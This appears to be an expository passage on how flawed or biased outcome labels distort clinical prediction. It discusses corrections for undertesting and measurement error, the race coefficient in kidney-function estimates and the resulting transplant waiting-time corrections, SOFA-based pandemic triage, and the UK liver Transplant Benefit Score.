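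The first penalty keeps the estimate close to the provisional label. The second applies the formula for the recorded rate to a single patient, where ŷt̂ is the chance that this patient is ill and has a positive test on file. An untested patient has no positive test on file, so the second penalty lowers the estimate, and lowers it more when t̂ is high.

Two untested patients might each have a provisional label of 0.30. The first resembles people whom doctors test 90 per cent of the time, and the second resembles people whom they test 20 per cent of the time. Minimising the penalty for each patient separately lowers the first estimate to 0.24 and the second only to 0.29. Patients from an undertested group therefore move up the ranking. The model also has to fit the real test results, which helps to stop the estimates from falling further in every round.

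The method needs several assumptions, and some of them are demanding:

- A patient's group affects the chance of a test but not the chance of illness, once the model has taken the recorded characteristics into account. This rules out the heart attack example.
- The record contains everything that influences both illness and the decision to test. If a doctor orders a culture because the patient looks grey, and nobody writes that down, tested patients will be sicker than untested patients with identical records.
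- The tests are accurate.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of a test. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, the data can't show how ill such patients are.

Chang and Wiens first tried the method on simulated data in which doctors tested the healthier group twice as often as the sicker one. Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657. Expectation maximisation raised it to 0.787, but training on tested patients alone did better, at 0.815. However, expectation maximisation gave more consistent results and a smaller difference in accuracy between the groups. Its worst AUC across the simulations was 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training on tested patients alone.

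They then used the records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90 per cent of whom had had a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as correct and hid some of them to imitate various ways doctors might decide whom to test. Their method reached a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best and 0.633 for a model trained on the full diagnoses. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller gap between Black and White patients, but one of those three ranked patients worse than chance.

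The method recovered most of the benefit of the hidden labels, though even a model trained on all the labels was weak at this task. The researchers could measure this only because they had hidden the labels themselves. A hospital that is actually missing test results can't make the same comparison. Chang and Wiens recommend evaluating any such model where it will be used before relying on it, for instance by running it alongside doctors without letting it affect their decisions.

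### Records that err in both directions

Some records show an illness that the patient does not have, and treatment can change how often each kind of mistake occurs. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, allow for both problems. In their model

recorded rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate),

where β is the share of ill patients who appear well in the records and α is the share of well patients who appear ill. With α at zero, this is the earlier formula, and 1 − β is the probability of detection. Rearranging it gives

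true rate = (recorded rate − α) / (1 − α − β).

If the recorded rate is 30 per cent, α is 0.05 and β is 0.40, the true rate is 0.25 / 0.55, or about 45 per cent.

Guerdan and colleagues estimate the error rates α and β separately for patients who received an intervention and patients who did not. They show why this is needed using the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, with high cost as the recorded sign of high medical need. Among patients outside the programme, 39 per cent of those with high need did not have high costs, and 37 per cent of those without high need did. Among enrolled patients, these figures were 13 per cent and 64 per cent. Enrolled patients probably had closer supervision, which leads to more bills whether or not the patient is very ill. Because most patients were not enrolled, a single pair of error rates would mainly reflect patients outside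 the programme and be badly wrong for those in it.

Their method trains one model of what happens with the intervention and another of what happens without it. It adjusts the training penalty for α and β, so that training on the flawed labels gives, on average, the same model as training on correct ones. It also reweights the patients, because those who received the intervention in the past may differ from those who did not. In simulations, a model that ignored all these problems was right 47 to 56 per cent of the time. The corrected model was right 73 to 75 per cent of the time when the researchers supplied the true error rates, close to the 77 per cent from training on the true outcomes. When the method estimated the error rates from the data, accuracy fell to between 65 and 69 per cent.

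Guerdan and colleagues estimate α and β from what they call anchors, which are facts about the true rate that come from outside the flawed records. α is estimated as the share of patients known not to have the illness who are recorded as having it, and β as the share of patients known to have it who are not recorded as having it. A reliable figure for how common the illness is can replace either group of patients.

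A wrong anchor can distort the estimate of how many cases the records missed. In data from Oregon's health insurance lottery, the highest predicted risk of a new chronic condition was about 85 per cent. An analyst who assumed the riskiest people were certain to fall ill would have concluded that the records missed about 15 per cent of cases, even if they had missed none. Guerdan and colleagues could detect the mistake because they had the uncorrupted labels.

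Guerdan and colleagues assume that the error rates α and β are the same for all patients who receive the same treatment. This assumption fails when doctors overlook illness more often in one group. They acknowledge this and suggest combining their method with others that allow error rates to vary by group. That would require anchors for each group, such as a survey that tests random samples of men and women whether or not they have symptoms.

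### The race coefficient in kidney function

In the US, records understated kidney disease in Black patients by a known amount. Laboratories multiplied the kidney function estimated from these patients' blood tests by a number that made their kidneys look healthier.

Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate, or how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. A healthy person's kidneys filter about half a cup a minute, according to WHYY's *How a clinical tool meant to predict kidney function could be hurting*. This rate is difficult to measure directly, so laboratories calculate an estimate (eGFR) from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function.

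From 1999, the standard equations for estimating kidney function also included whether the patient was Black. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*, the two most widely used equations, MDRD and its successor CKD-EPI, multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.210 and 1.159 respectively. A Black patient's result was therefore 21 or 16 per cent higher than that of a White patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level.

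The difference mattered most around an eGFR of 20. American transplant candidates start accruing waiting time when they begin regular dialysis, or earlier if they are on the list with an eGFR of 20 or below. Waiting time is a major factor in who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor.

Consider two patients, one White and one Black, who would both have an eGFR of 18 without the coefficient. The White patient can start accruing waiting time. The Black patient's reported result is

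18 × 1.159 = 20.9,

so no waiting time accrues. With the older equation it would be 21.8. The Black patient's unadjusted eGFR has to fall to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3, before the clock can start. If it is falling by 2 points a year, the coefficient costs this patient about 16 months.

Developers use numbers like the equations' output as labels, although the equations themselves were not machine learning models. A model trained to predict when a patient's reported eGFR would reach 20 would predict that Black patients' kidney function declines later than it does. As with cost, the model could still pass a calibration check.

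#### Accuracy and drug doses

The equations' developers were trying to match direct measurements of filtration. In the studies they relied on, Black participants had higher creatinine levels, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. If creatinine is higher in Black patients with the same kidney function, an equation without a race term will underestimate that function. An estimate that is too low can also harm patients, because doctors use eGFR to set doses of drugs that the kidneys clear, and they may give too little of a drug or withhold it.

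People were still making these arguments in 2020, when the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on the question. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026), some people thought that removing race would be an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice. Others replied that the race coefficient itself lacked scientific merit, since it reduced race to a yes-or-no question and ignored genetic ancestry and social circumstances.

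Critics also dispute the original evidence for the race coefficient. Some of the studies included few Black patients, and Obayemi and colleagues describe the claim about muscle mass as a misconception. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that commonly used estimates did not match directly measured kidney function well. When eGFR was calculated without the coefficient, patients reached a value below 20 significantly sooner.

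Zelnick and colleagues' result weakens the claim that the coefficient made estimates accurate, but it does not show that estimates without the coefficient are accurate for individual patients. If the estimates are this rough, the difference between 18 and 20.9 is a weak reason to treat two people differently.

Part of the dispute comes from using one estimate of kidney function both to set drug doses and to decide when a patient can join the transplant waiting list. In dosing, errors in either direction can be dangerous. For the waiting list, an overestimate can delay a patient's listing by years, while an underestimate starts their waiting time somewhat early, which disadvantages other candidates. The best estimate for dosing therefore may not be the best rule for listing. UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) mentions an earlier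 study which found that registering Black patients at a slightly higher level of kidney function than White patients might make access to transplants more equal. This would change the threshold rather than the measurement, but the decision would still use race.

In 2021 the task force recommended removing race from the calculation. Race-free equations can use creatinine alone or add cystatin C, a second marker of kidney function in the blood. UCSF reports that the creatinine-only equation seemed likely to do the most to reduce racial differences in the waiting time patients accrue before dialysis. The equation using both markers still left a difference. Ku, one of the researchers, said the findings needed confirmation in other groups of patients.

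### Giving back lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplant waiting lists, prohibited race-based eGFR calculations from 27 July 2022. The ban did not correct the records of Black patients who were already on the list with a start date that was too late. A second policy, in force from 5 January 2023, required every kidney transplant programme to search its patients' records and apply for the missing waiting time.

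According to *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a programme had to document that a patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race adjustment and would have been 20 or below without it. The patient's waiting time then counted from the date of that result. The patient in the example above, with a reported eGFR of 20.9, would qualify from the day of the blood test.

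This wrong label was easier to correct than most, because anyone who could find an old blood test could recalculate the result without estimating how many cases the records had missed.

The network had processed 14,701 waiting time corrections for 13,528 patients by 3 January 2024, according to the *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024). The median gain in waiting time was 1.7 years and the largest was 21 years.

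#### Effect on transplants

Khazanchi and colleagues published the main evaluation in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026. HCPLive reports that they analysed 181,314 adults on the waiting list, of whom 56,344 were Black. The policy had given 21,119 candidates additional time, totalling 51,061 years, again with a median of 1.7 years.

The study, an interrupted time series, compared transplant rates before and after January 2023 and estimated both the immediate change and the later trend. Among Black candidates, the rate immediately rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. Among all other candidates, the rate showed no significant immediate change (interval −1.8 to 0.7), then fell at the same pace. Because both rates fell together, the later decline does not indicate that Black candidates were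 losing their relative gain.

This comparison can't rule out other causes. The data began in January 2022, so the first ban on race-based equations, which should also have helped Black patients, took effect in the middle of the "before" period. Howell counted only 145 corrections in January and February 2023, and the monthly number peaked at 2,320 in June. Treating the change as an immediate jump in January therefore simplifies what must have been a more gradual change.

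A study by Lyden and colleagues also supports the direction of the result. It examined 166,099 candidates from 14 months before the policy to 14 months after, adjusting for characteristics such as diagnosis, insurance and time on dialysis. Transplants from deceased donors increased significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races.

If the number of kidneys had been fixed, one group's gain would have meant roughly 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for other candidates, because there are a little over twice as many of them. The study's confidence interval excludes a loss that large, but not a smaller one. The total number of transplants was rising over these years, which would have reduced any effect on other candidates. In a commentary quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the physician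 L. Ebony Boulware wrote that the findings suggest the policy did not harm people of other races.

The corrections show no sign so far of having reduced deaths on the waiting list. Lyden and colleagues found that mortality was declining with no apparent difference between Black and other candidates. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it, a period that overlaps with the corrections. Deaths fell from 5.14 to 4.27 per 100 patient-years among Black candidates, but they fell in every other group too. Most people who received extra time were still waiting for a kidney when these analyses ended, so an effect on survival could appear later.

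#### Who got time back

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that fewer than one in three Black candidates received extra time. The figure of 56,344 must be a narrower count, because 21,119 is 37 per cent of it. Some of the other candidates were not due any extra time. But all 230 active kidney programmes had certified that they had submitted every correction due, and results still varied widely between them. Obayemi and colleagues cite two earlier single-centre studies in which 26 and 54.3 per cent of the patients under review gained time. At their own centre, Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, 39.8 per cent did.

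The Northwestern centre reviewed 274 Black patients. By the time it reached them, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. The centre's system lacked the laboratory results that another 104 (38 per cent) needed. Kidney patients have blood tests in emergency departments, family practices and commercial laboratories, and no central archive holds all the results.

Missing tests therefore also limited the correction. A patient whose kidney disease went unnoticed until emergency dialysis has no earlier eGFR to recalculate, however long the disease had been developing. The transplant researcher Jesse Schold found that 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, with variation between centres (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*). He suggested that patients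 with better access to care probably had more old results to find. Obayemi and colleagues found no significant difference in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation between patients who gained waiting time and those who didn't, but a study of 274 patients at one centre could easily miss such a difference. Centres may also have differed in how much staff time they had for the search.

Obayemi and colleagues propose giving patients dedicated staff to help them request old results, and requiring centres to document their searches for those results. Neither step would help people who never got onto a waiting list. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, says the remaining challenge is getting onto the list. Many patients still join it late. In Li's data, 71.4 per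 cent of the Black patients who joined in the two years after the ban on race-based equations had already started dialysis, compared with 74.6 per cent in the two years before.

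## Predicted survival when past treatment was unequal

Hospitals record deaths more reliably than illness, because nobody has to order a test to find out whether a patient died. This makes survival an attractive target for a model. But a hospital deciding whom to treat needs to know how patients would fare with the treatment it is about to offer, and death records show only how past patients fared with the treatment they received.

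### Survival with which treatment?

A potential outcome, such as Y(0) or Y(1), is the outcome a patient would have under a particular treatment. To distinguish survival under the historical policy from survival under a stated treatment, we need a potential outcome for each treatment a patient might receive, such as Y(none), Y(late) and Y(prompt). Survival under the historical policy is an average of the outcomes that happened. Survival under prompt treatment is the average of Y(prompt) over everyone in the group, including people who never received prompt treatment.

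Suppose an infection kills 60 per cent of untreated patients and 20 per cent of those treated promptly, in both the city and the countryside. City patients have always had prompt treatment. Rural patients have had to travel for treatment, so they have received it late, and 40 per cent of those treated have died.

| | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without treatment | 60% | 60% |
| Deaths among treated patients in the records | 20% | 40% |
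| Benefit estimated from the records | 40 points | 20 points |
| Benefit of prompt treatment | 40 points | 40 points |

A hospital with 100 courses of the drug asks a system to save as many lives as possible. Based on the records, 100 courses would save an estimated 40 lives in the city or 20 in the countryside, so the system gives every course to city patients. If the hospital can now treat everyone promptly, a course would save as many lives in the countryside as in the city, and the system has no basis for favouring city patients.

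The 20-point estimate is correct for late treatment. If rural patients keep arriving late, the drug will save fewer of them, and a system that maximises lives saved will correctly send it to the city. But the system cannot identify the option of ending the delay, which would save another 20 lives for every 100 rural patients treated, because its data uses a single category, "treated", for both prompt and late care.

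Recording the time of treatment would separate the two, but the hospital would still need some rural patients who had received prompt care. Those patients might also differ from the rest, for instance by being less ill or having a relative with a car. If no rural patient ever received prompt treatment, the hospital has to assume that the drug would work as well for them as it did in the city. That is a medical judgement, which the hospital can't test using its records. The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, over a whole sequence of treatments.

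The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk made the opposite mistake, because their records reflected better care than other patients got. Later researchers cite the 1997 comparison of pneumonia models by Cooper, Caruana and others as an early source for the idea that using a model to guide treatment is itself an intervention whose effects need testing.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

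Once doctors use a survival model, its predictions affect who gets treated and therefore who survives. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when a model can harm patients and still look accurate. By "accurate" they mean that it discriminates well, which means it ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who won't. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUC.

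In their main example, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it helped.

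An invented example shows what happens to the AUC. Of 100 patients, 50 have slow-growing tumours and 50 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 30 of the first group and 20 of the second survive six months. Without radiotherapy, 30 of the first group still survive six months, but only 10 of the second do.

When a model sorts patients into just two groups, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors it rated as good prospects and the share of patients who died whom it rated as poor ones. Before the change, these shares were 30 of 50 and 30 of 50, for an AUC of 0.60. Afterwards they are 30 of 40 and 40 of 60, for an AUC of 0.71. The model appears to have improved even though ten more patients have died within six months.

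van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups and changes the treatment of one of them, and that the mix of patients stays the same. For a treatment that helps both groups, their results come down to four cases:

| New rule | Previous policy | AUC after the change | Effect on patients |
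|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those with the best prognosis | Treat everyone | Rises | Harmful |
| Treat those with the best prognosis | Treat no one | Rises | Beneficial |
| Treat those with the worst prognosis | Treat everyone | Falls | Harmful |
| Treat those with the worst prognosis | Treat no one | Falls | Beneficial |

The rule can raise or lower the AUC depending on which patients it favours, but whether patients benefit depends on the treatment they were getting before. A hospital that looks only at the AUC could therefore keep a harmful model or abandon a good one. For example, a preventive drug might work so well that the patients the model rated as high-risk stop having heart attacks, which would lower the AUC.

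Even in simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 after deployment while patients did worse. A high AUC before deployment does not rule out this harm, because the proof holds however well the model discriminated at the start.

Checking calibration would help in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Any model that improves survival must therefore lose calibration too. The hospital has to check whether outcomes improved or worsened, and whether something other than the model could have changed them. If it only refits the model to the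 new records, it starts the same feedback loop as in the ECMO example, and the refitted model will pass the next calibration check.

The proof assumes that the old policy treated everyone alike, so it does not directly cover a group that received worse care in the past. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated histories to future work, but they warn that doctors may withhold effective treatment from such a group because its predicted outcomes are poor. Some scores are already meant to guide such decisions. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is intended to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

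Even a correct prediction of futility can stop doctors from learning who would have survived with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) includes cases where the patient would have died anyway and the prediction changed only how they died. If doctors withdraw treatment from everyone with a certain score, the records can't distinguish these patients from those who would have lived with treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, which only works if some doctors keep overruling the model.

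The most direct test is a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to a random selection of doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard this as the best evidence that a model is safe to use, and they criticise American and European regulators' guidance for focusing on predictive performance.

### The SOFA score in pandemic triage

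During the COVID-19 pandemic, US states planned for ventilator shortages. Their plans, called crisis standards of care, generally gave priority to the patients most likely to survive. This is a reasonable way to rank patients by benefit, since someone who needs a ventilator and doesn't get one will usually die. Most plans relied largely on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to estimate survival, according to ASPR TRACIE, a US government information service for health emergencies.

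SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, and a higher total, up to 24, means worse organ failure. It is a simple sum, not a machine learning model, and its designers intended it for monitoring intensive care patients with sepsis. Planners used it to forecast survival by dividing the totals into priority tiers. A widely copied system from Pennsylvania put patients with fewer than 6 points first and those with 12 or more last.

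Ashana and colleagues (2021) tested the SOFA score on 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, of whom 27,644 were Black. It overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. A more complex score based on laboratory results ranked patients better, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.68 for SOFA, but erred in the same directions.

The team then simulated a triage plan and found that 9.4 per cent of all Black patients would wrongly miss the top priority group. Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, a post by one of the researchers, clarifies that the abstract's other figure, 81.6 per cent, is the share of Black patients in the lower priority groups who belonged in the top one. The two figures imply that about 11.5 per cent of all Black patients were in the lower groups.

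Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, found much the same in 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 hospitals. Black and White patients both had a median score of 4, but in the top tier of the Pennsylvania system, 2.7 per cent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 per cent of White patients. The researchers had to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by 2 points to equalise the odds of death among those who would get a ventilator.

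They used that adjustment to calculate what share of Black patients the plans would wrongly place in a lower priority tier. In a severe shortage, when only the top tier would get ventilators, the share was up to 15.6 per cent. In a mild shortage, when only the bottom tier would be excluded, it was 2.3 per cent, but those 379 patients were more than half of the 669 Black patients who would have been refused.

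These are estimates of what the plans would have done. When the Penn post appeared in 2021, no hospital had needed to use its plan.

#### Conflicting results

*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (2021) found no significant link between race and priority score among 1,127 patients at two US hospitals. Miller and colleagues reply that this study compared how many people of each race fell into each tier, not how many in each tier survived. In their own data, White and Black stays were spread across the tiers in almost the same proportions, with 68.0 per cent of White stays and 66.9 per cent of Black stays in the top tier, but survival within that tier differed between the two groups.

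Priority did differ at other hospitals. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* covers 498 intensive care patients whom staff scored during a COVID-19 surge in case they had to ration care. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest priority group. The scoring system also counted longer-term life expectancy, so SOFA may not fully explain the difference.

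Miller's patients were from 2014 and 2015, so it was unclear whether the error would persist in a pandemic. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) largely settled this with data on 7,660 patients, 90 per cent of them COVID-positive, at 22 hospitals. SOFA overestimated Black patients' mortality in both regions studied. It predicted 23.6 per cent in the Chicago area, where 20.5 per cent died, and 13.6 per cent around St Louis, where 12.0 per cent died.

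#### Why the score is wrong

Creatinine, the blood marker behind the race coefficient in kidney function estimates, is probably part of the explanation. SOFA adds points for high creatinine because it can mean that the kidneys are failing now, but in someone with chronic kidney disease it may have been high for years. In Miller's data, 20.4 per cent of Black patients and 11.9 per cent of White patients had a history of kidney disease, and Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same kidney points. When Ashana and colleagues dropped creatinine from the score, the racial error shrank.

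Black patients in Miller's study were also nearly eight years younger on average, and younger people survive critical illness more often. But the difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and the reason for admission, and they could not establish its cause.

SOFA therefore differs from the late-treatment example, where the records correctly showed that more rural patients died. Black patients survived more often than their SOFA scores implied, so the error is in how the score converts blood tests and other measurements into a risk. Unequal care may have contributed by leaving more people with damaged kidneys, but the studies did not test this.

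Correcting the score would not change another rule in some plans, which gave lower priority to patients with serious long-term illness because it does shorten survival. When Miller and colleagues applied Pennsylvania's version of this rule, it lowered the priority of 9.6 per cent of Black patients and 6.8 per cent of White patients. Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt (2023), in *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity*, review criticism that such plans assume everyone started with the same baseline health. Ranking patients by a perfectly calibrated survival forecast would still count the effects of past disadvantage against them.

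#### Age

SOFA's errors by age are much larger than its errors by race. In the St Louis data, SOFA scores implied a mortality of 13 per cent for patients under 40, of whom 5 per cent died, and 14 per cent for patients over 80, of whom 31 per cent died. A plan based on SOFA alone would therefore give older patients more priority, and younger patients less, than their actual survival justifies.

Many states had removed age from their plans after federal civil rights officials warned in 2020 against denying care based on stereotypes about age or disability. Hermsen and colleagues argue that the law permits age as a predictor of short-term survival, though no court has tested this. Adding age raised the AUC in St Louis from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.62. It did little to reduce the racial error there. Predicted deaths among Black patients fell only from 13.6 to 13.4 per cent, still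 above the 12.0 per cent who died.

A lottery is also easier to defend when the forecast is this weak, because ranking patients by SOFA may save few extra lives. Mikell and colleagues describe a simulation by Bhavani and colleagues of ventilator allocation for COVID-19 patients. When ventilators were allocated by SOFA score alone, Black patients survived significantly less often than average. A lottery removed the significant racial differences but saved the fewest lives of the methods compared. Giving ventilators to the youngest patients first saved the most lives, and more Black patients survived than under the lottery, probably because Black patients with severe COVID-19 tended to be younger. Older patients would be less likely to get a ventilator under that rule.

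### When a high risk of death brings care and when it brings exclusion

Two hypothetical patients each have a 20 per cent chance of dying, but a score wrongly puts one of them at 30 per cent. The hospital normally moves anyone above 25 per cent to a closely monitored bed, so the patient with the inflated score gets one. In a crisis, the hospital refuses ventilators to anyone above that threshold, so the same patient goes without. With a corrected score, this patient would not get the monitored bed on an ordinary day but could get a ventilator in a crisis.

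The same thing happens when the deaths are real but reflect poor care. Suppose that in the earlier example half the patients in each place went untreated. Overall, 40 per cent of city patients and 50 per cent of rural patients would have died of the same infection. An outreach service that visits high-risk people first would start with rural patients, and might make up for some of the past delay. A hospital that reserves its drugs for likely survivors would start with city patients and prolong the rural patients' disadvantage. A transplant score such as the UK's for livers can have both effects, because it raises a patient's priority for a high risk of death without a transplant but lowers it for a high risk of death after one.

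A fairness check on the model alone is therefore not enough. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, note that a model that predicts accurately for every group can be assumed to serve every group when the benefit of treatment rises or falls steadily with risk and there is no limit on how many people can be treated. A ventilator shortage violates the second condition because it limits how many patients can be treated.

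### Changes to the triage plans

Massachusetts issued its plan on 7 April 2020 and revised it on 20 April, after state legislators and others objected that it would put White patients ahead of patients of colour. The state revised the plan again that October, according to the title page of the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). In interim rules of January 2022, Oregon told hospitals to consider only short-term survival, not quality of life or long-term prospects, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

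Colorado changed the score itself in May 2022. Anuj Mehta, a physician who helped draft the state's standards, told the responsible committee that Black patients did better than White patients with the same SOFA score, and it agreed to adjust the kidney component. Colorado Politics' *Colorado medical experts approve changes to hospital crisis standards* (2022) reports that the committee also stopped the rules from penalising people with disabilities for being nonverbal. SOFA measures brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which awards points for speech, so someone who has never spoken can score as if they were losing consciousness. Colorado had never activated its hospital standards during the pandemic, so nobody knows how either version would have worked in practice.

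Progress elsewhere was uneven. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* (2023) examined 32 state plans with written triage procedures. Twenty-seven restricted care for people with certain listed conditions or a limited predicted survival after leaving hospital, and 12 states updated or withdrew their plans while the researchers were searching. Despite criticism of SOFA, crisis plans almost everywhere still use it to predict short-term survival, and most count only the patient's score on the day of triage, according to *Simulating crisis triage* (2026).

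## Organ allocation by predicted years of life gained

The pandemic plans ranked patients by a single forecast of survival. Since March 2018, the UK has offered many donated livers according to the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), which is how long a patient is predicted to live with the liver minus how long they are predicted to live without a transplant. Allen, Taylor and colleagues believe this was the first scheme to offer organs by predicted benefit (*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, 2024).

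In practice, the score gives older patients far more priority than younger patients with equally severe liver disease, in large part because of a technical decision to count only the first five years of survival.

### How the score works

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and doctors at each centre generally chose the patient in greatest need. In November 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, set up a working group to look for a better system. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day patients joined the list. A year later, the group chose a system based on transplant benefit.

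The score ranks most adults waiting for a non-emergency transplant, but only for livers from donors declared dead by brain-death criteria. When such a liver becomes available and no higher-priority patient needs it, a computer scores everyone on the list with a compatible blood group and a weight within 20 kg of the donor's. Staff offer the liver to the patient with the highest score, then work down the list if the patient's centre declines. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to a centre, which chooses the patient.

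NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), the methods paper behind the score, describes two Cox models. One predicts survival on the waiting list and originally used data from 4,827 adults who joined it between 2006 and 2012. The other predicts survival after a transplant and used data from 3,484 operations in the same years. A Cox model starts from the survival curve of an average patient and raises or lowers the risk according to characteristics such as the patient's age and blood results.

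The waiting-list model counts patients who died and patients whom doctors removed from the list because their condition had deteriorated. The transplant model counts deaths and failures of the new liver, including failures that the patient survives.

Let S₀(t) be the predicted chance of surviving t years without a transplant, and S₁(t) the chance with this particular liver. The score is the area between the two curves over five years:

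TBS = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt.

The area under each curve is the average time a patient would live within the next five years. The score is in days, so it can't exceed about 1,826, the number of days in five years.

### What a five-year limit leaves out

Suppose a 30-year-old would live four more years without a transplant and 30 with one. A 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 with. The years each would gain depend on where the counting stops:

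| Years gained | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Over a lifetime | 26 | 11 |
| Within 5 years | 1 | 4 |
| Within 10 years | 6 | 9 |
| Within 20 years | 16 | 11 |

The five-year limit removes 25 of the younger patient's 26 years and seven of the older patient's 11, which reverses their order and puts the older patient first. The older patient would still rank first with a ten-year limit, and the two would tie only with a 15-year limit.

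In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the limit "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients", as quoted by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The developers had chosen five years because they had data for that period but lacked longer follow-up.

The limit also turns a measure of benefit into something close to a measure of need. About 85 per cent of recipients survive at least five years, so with the limit applied, expected survival with a transplant is around four and a half years for most groups of patients. The score subtracts expected survival without a transplant from this nearly constant figure, so it ranks patients mostly by how long they are expected to survive without one. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its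 designers had promoted it for taking survival after the operation into account.

### Equal disease, unequal scores

Attia and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of age using the records of people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 patients, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers combined their ages and blood results with representative synthetic data to calculate scores. They measured severity with UKELD, a simpler British formula that uses a few blood tests. The medians were:

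| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Two other severity formulas, from the US and from Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs, also showed no difference between the age groups, but the older patients' median score was nearly twice that of the younger patients. Subtracting the medians gives a gap of 624 days, of which 598 come from the forecast without a transplant and only 26 from the forecast with one.

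The waiting-list forecast may be partly right. A 65-year-old could well die sooner than a 30-year-old with the same blood results, and if so, the older patient has the greater need. But a calculation of life-years gained should weigh that need against the younger patient's decades of life after a transplant, and the five-year limit excludes nearly all of those decades.

Attia and colleagues modelled scores for patients at one Scottish unit. They found that an older patient could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said in the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The Scottish figures suggest that reaching such a score was very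 difficult for them but not impossible. These figures don't show who received livers across the country, but livers did move from younger to older patients nationally after the scheme began.

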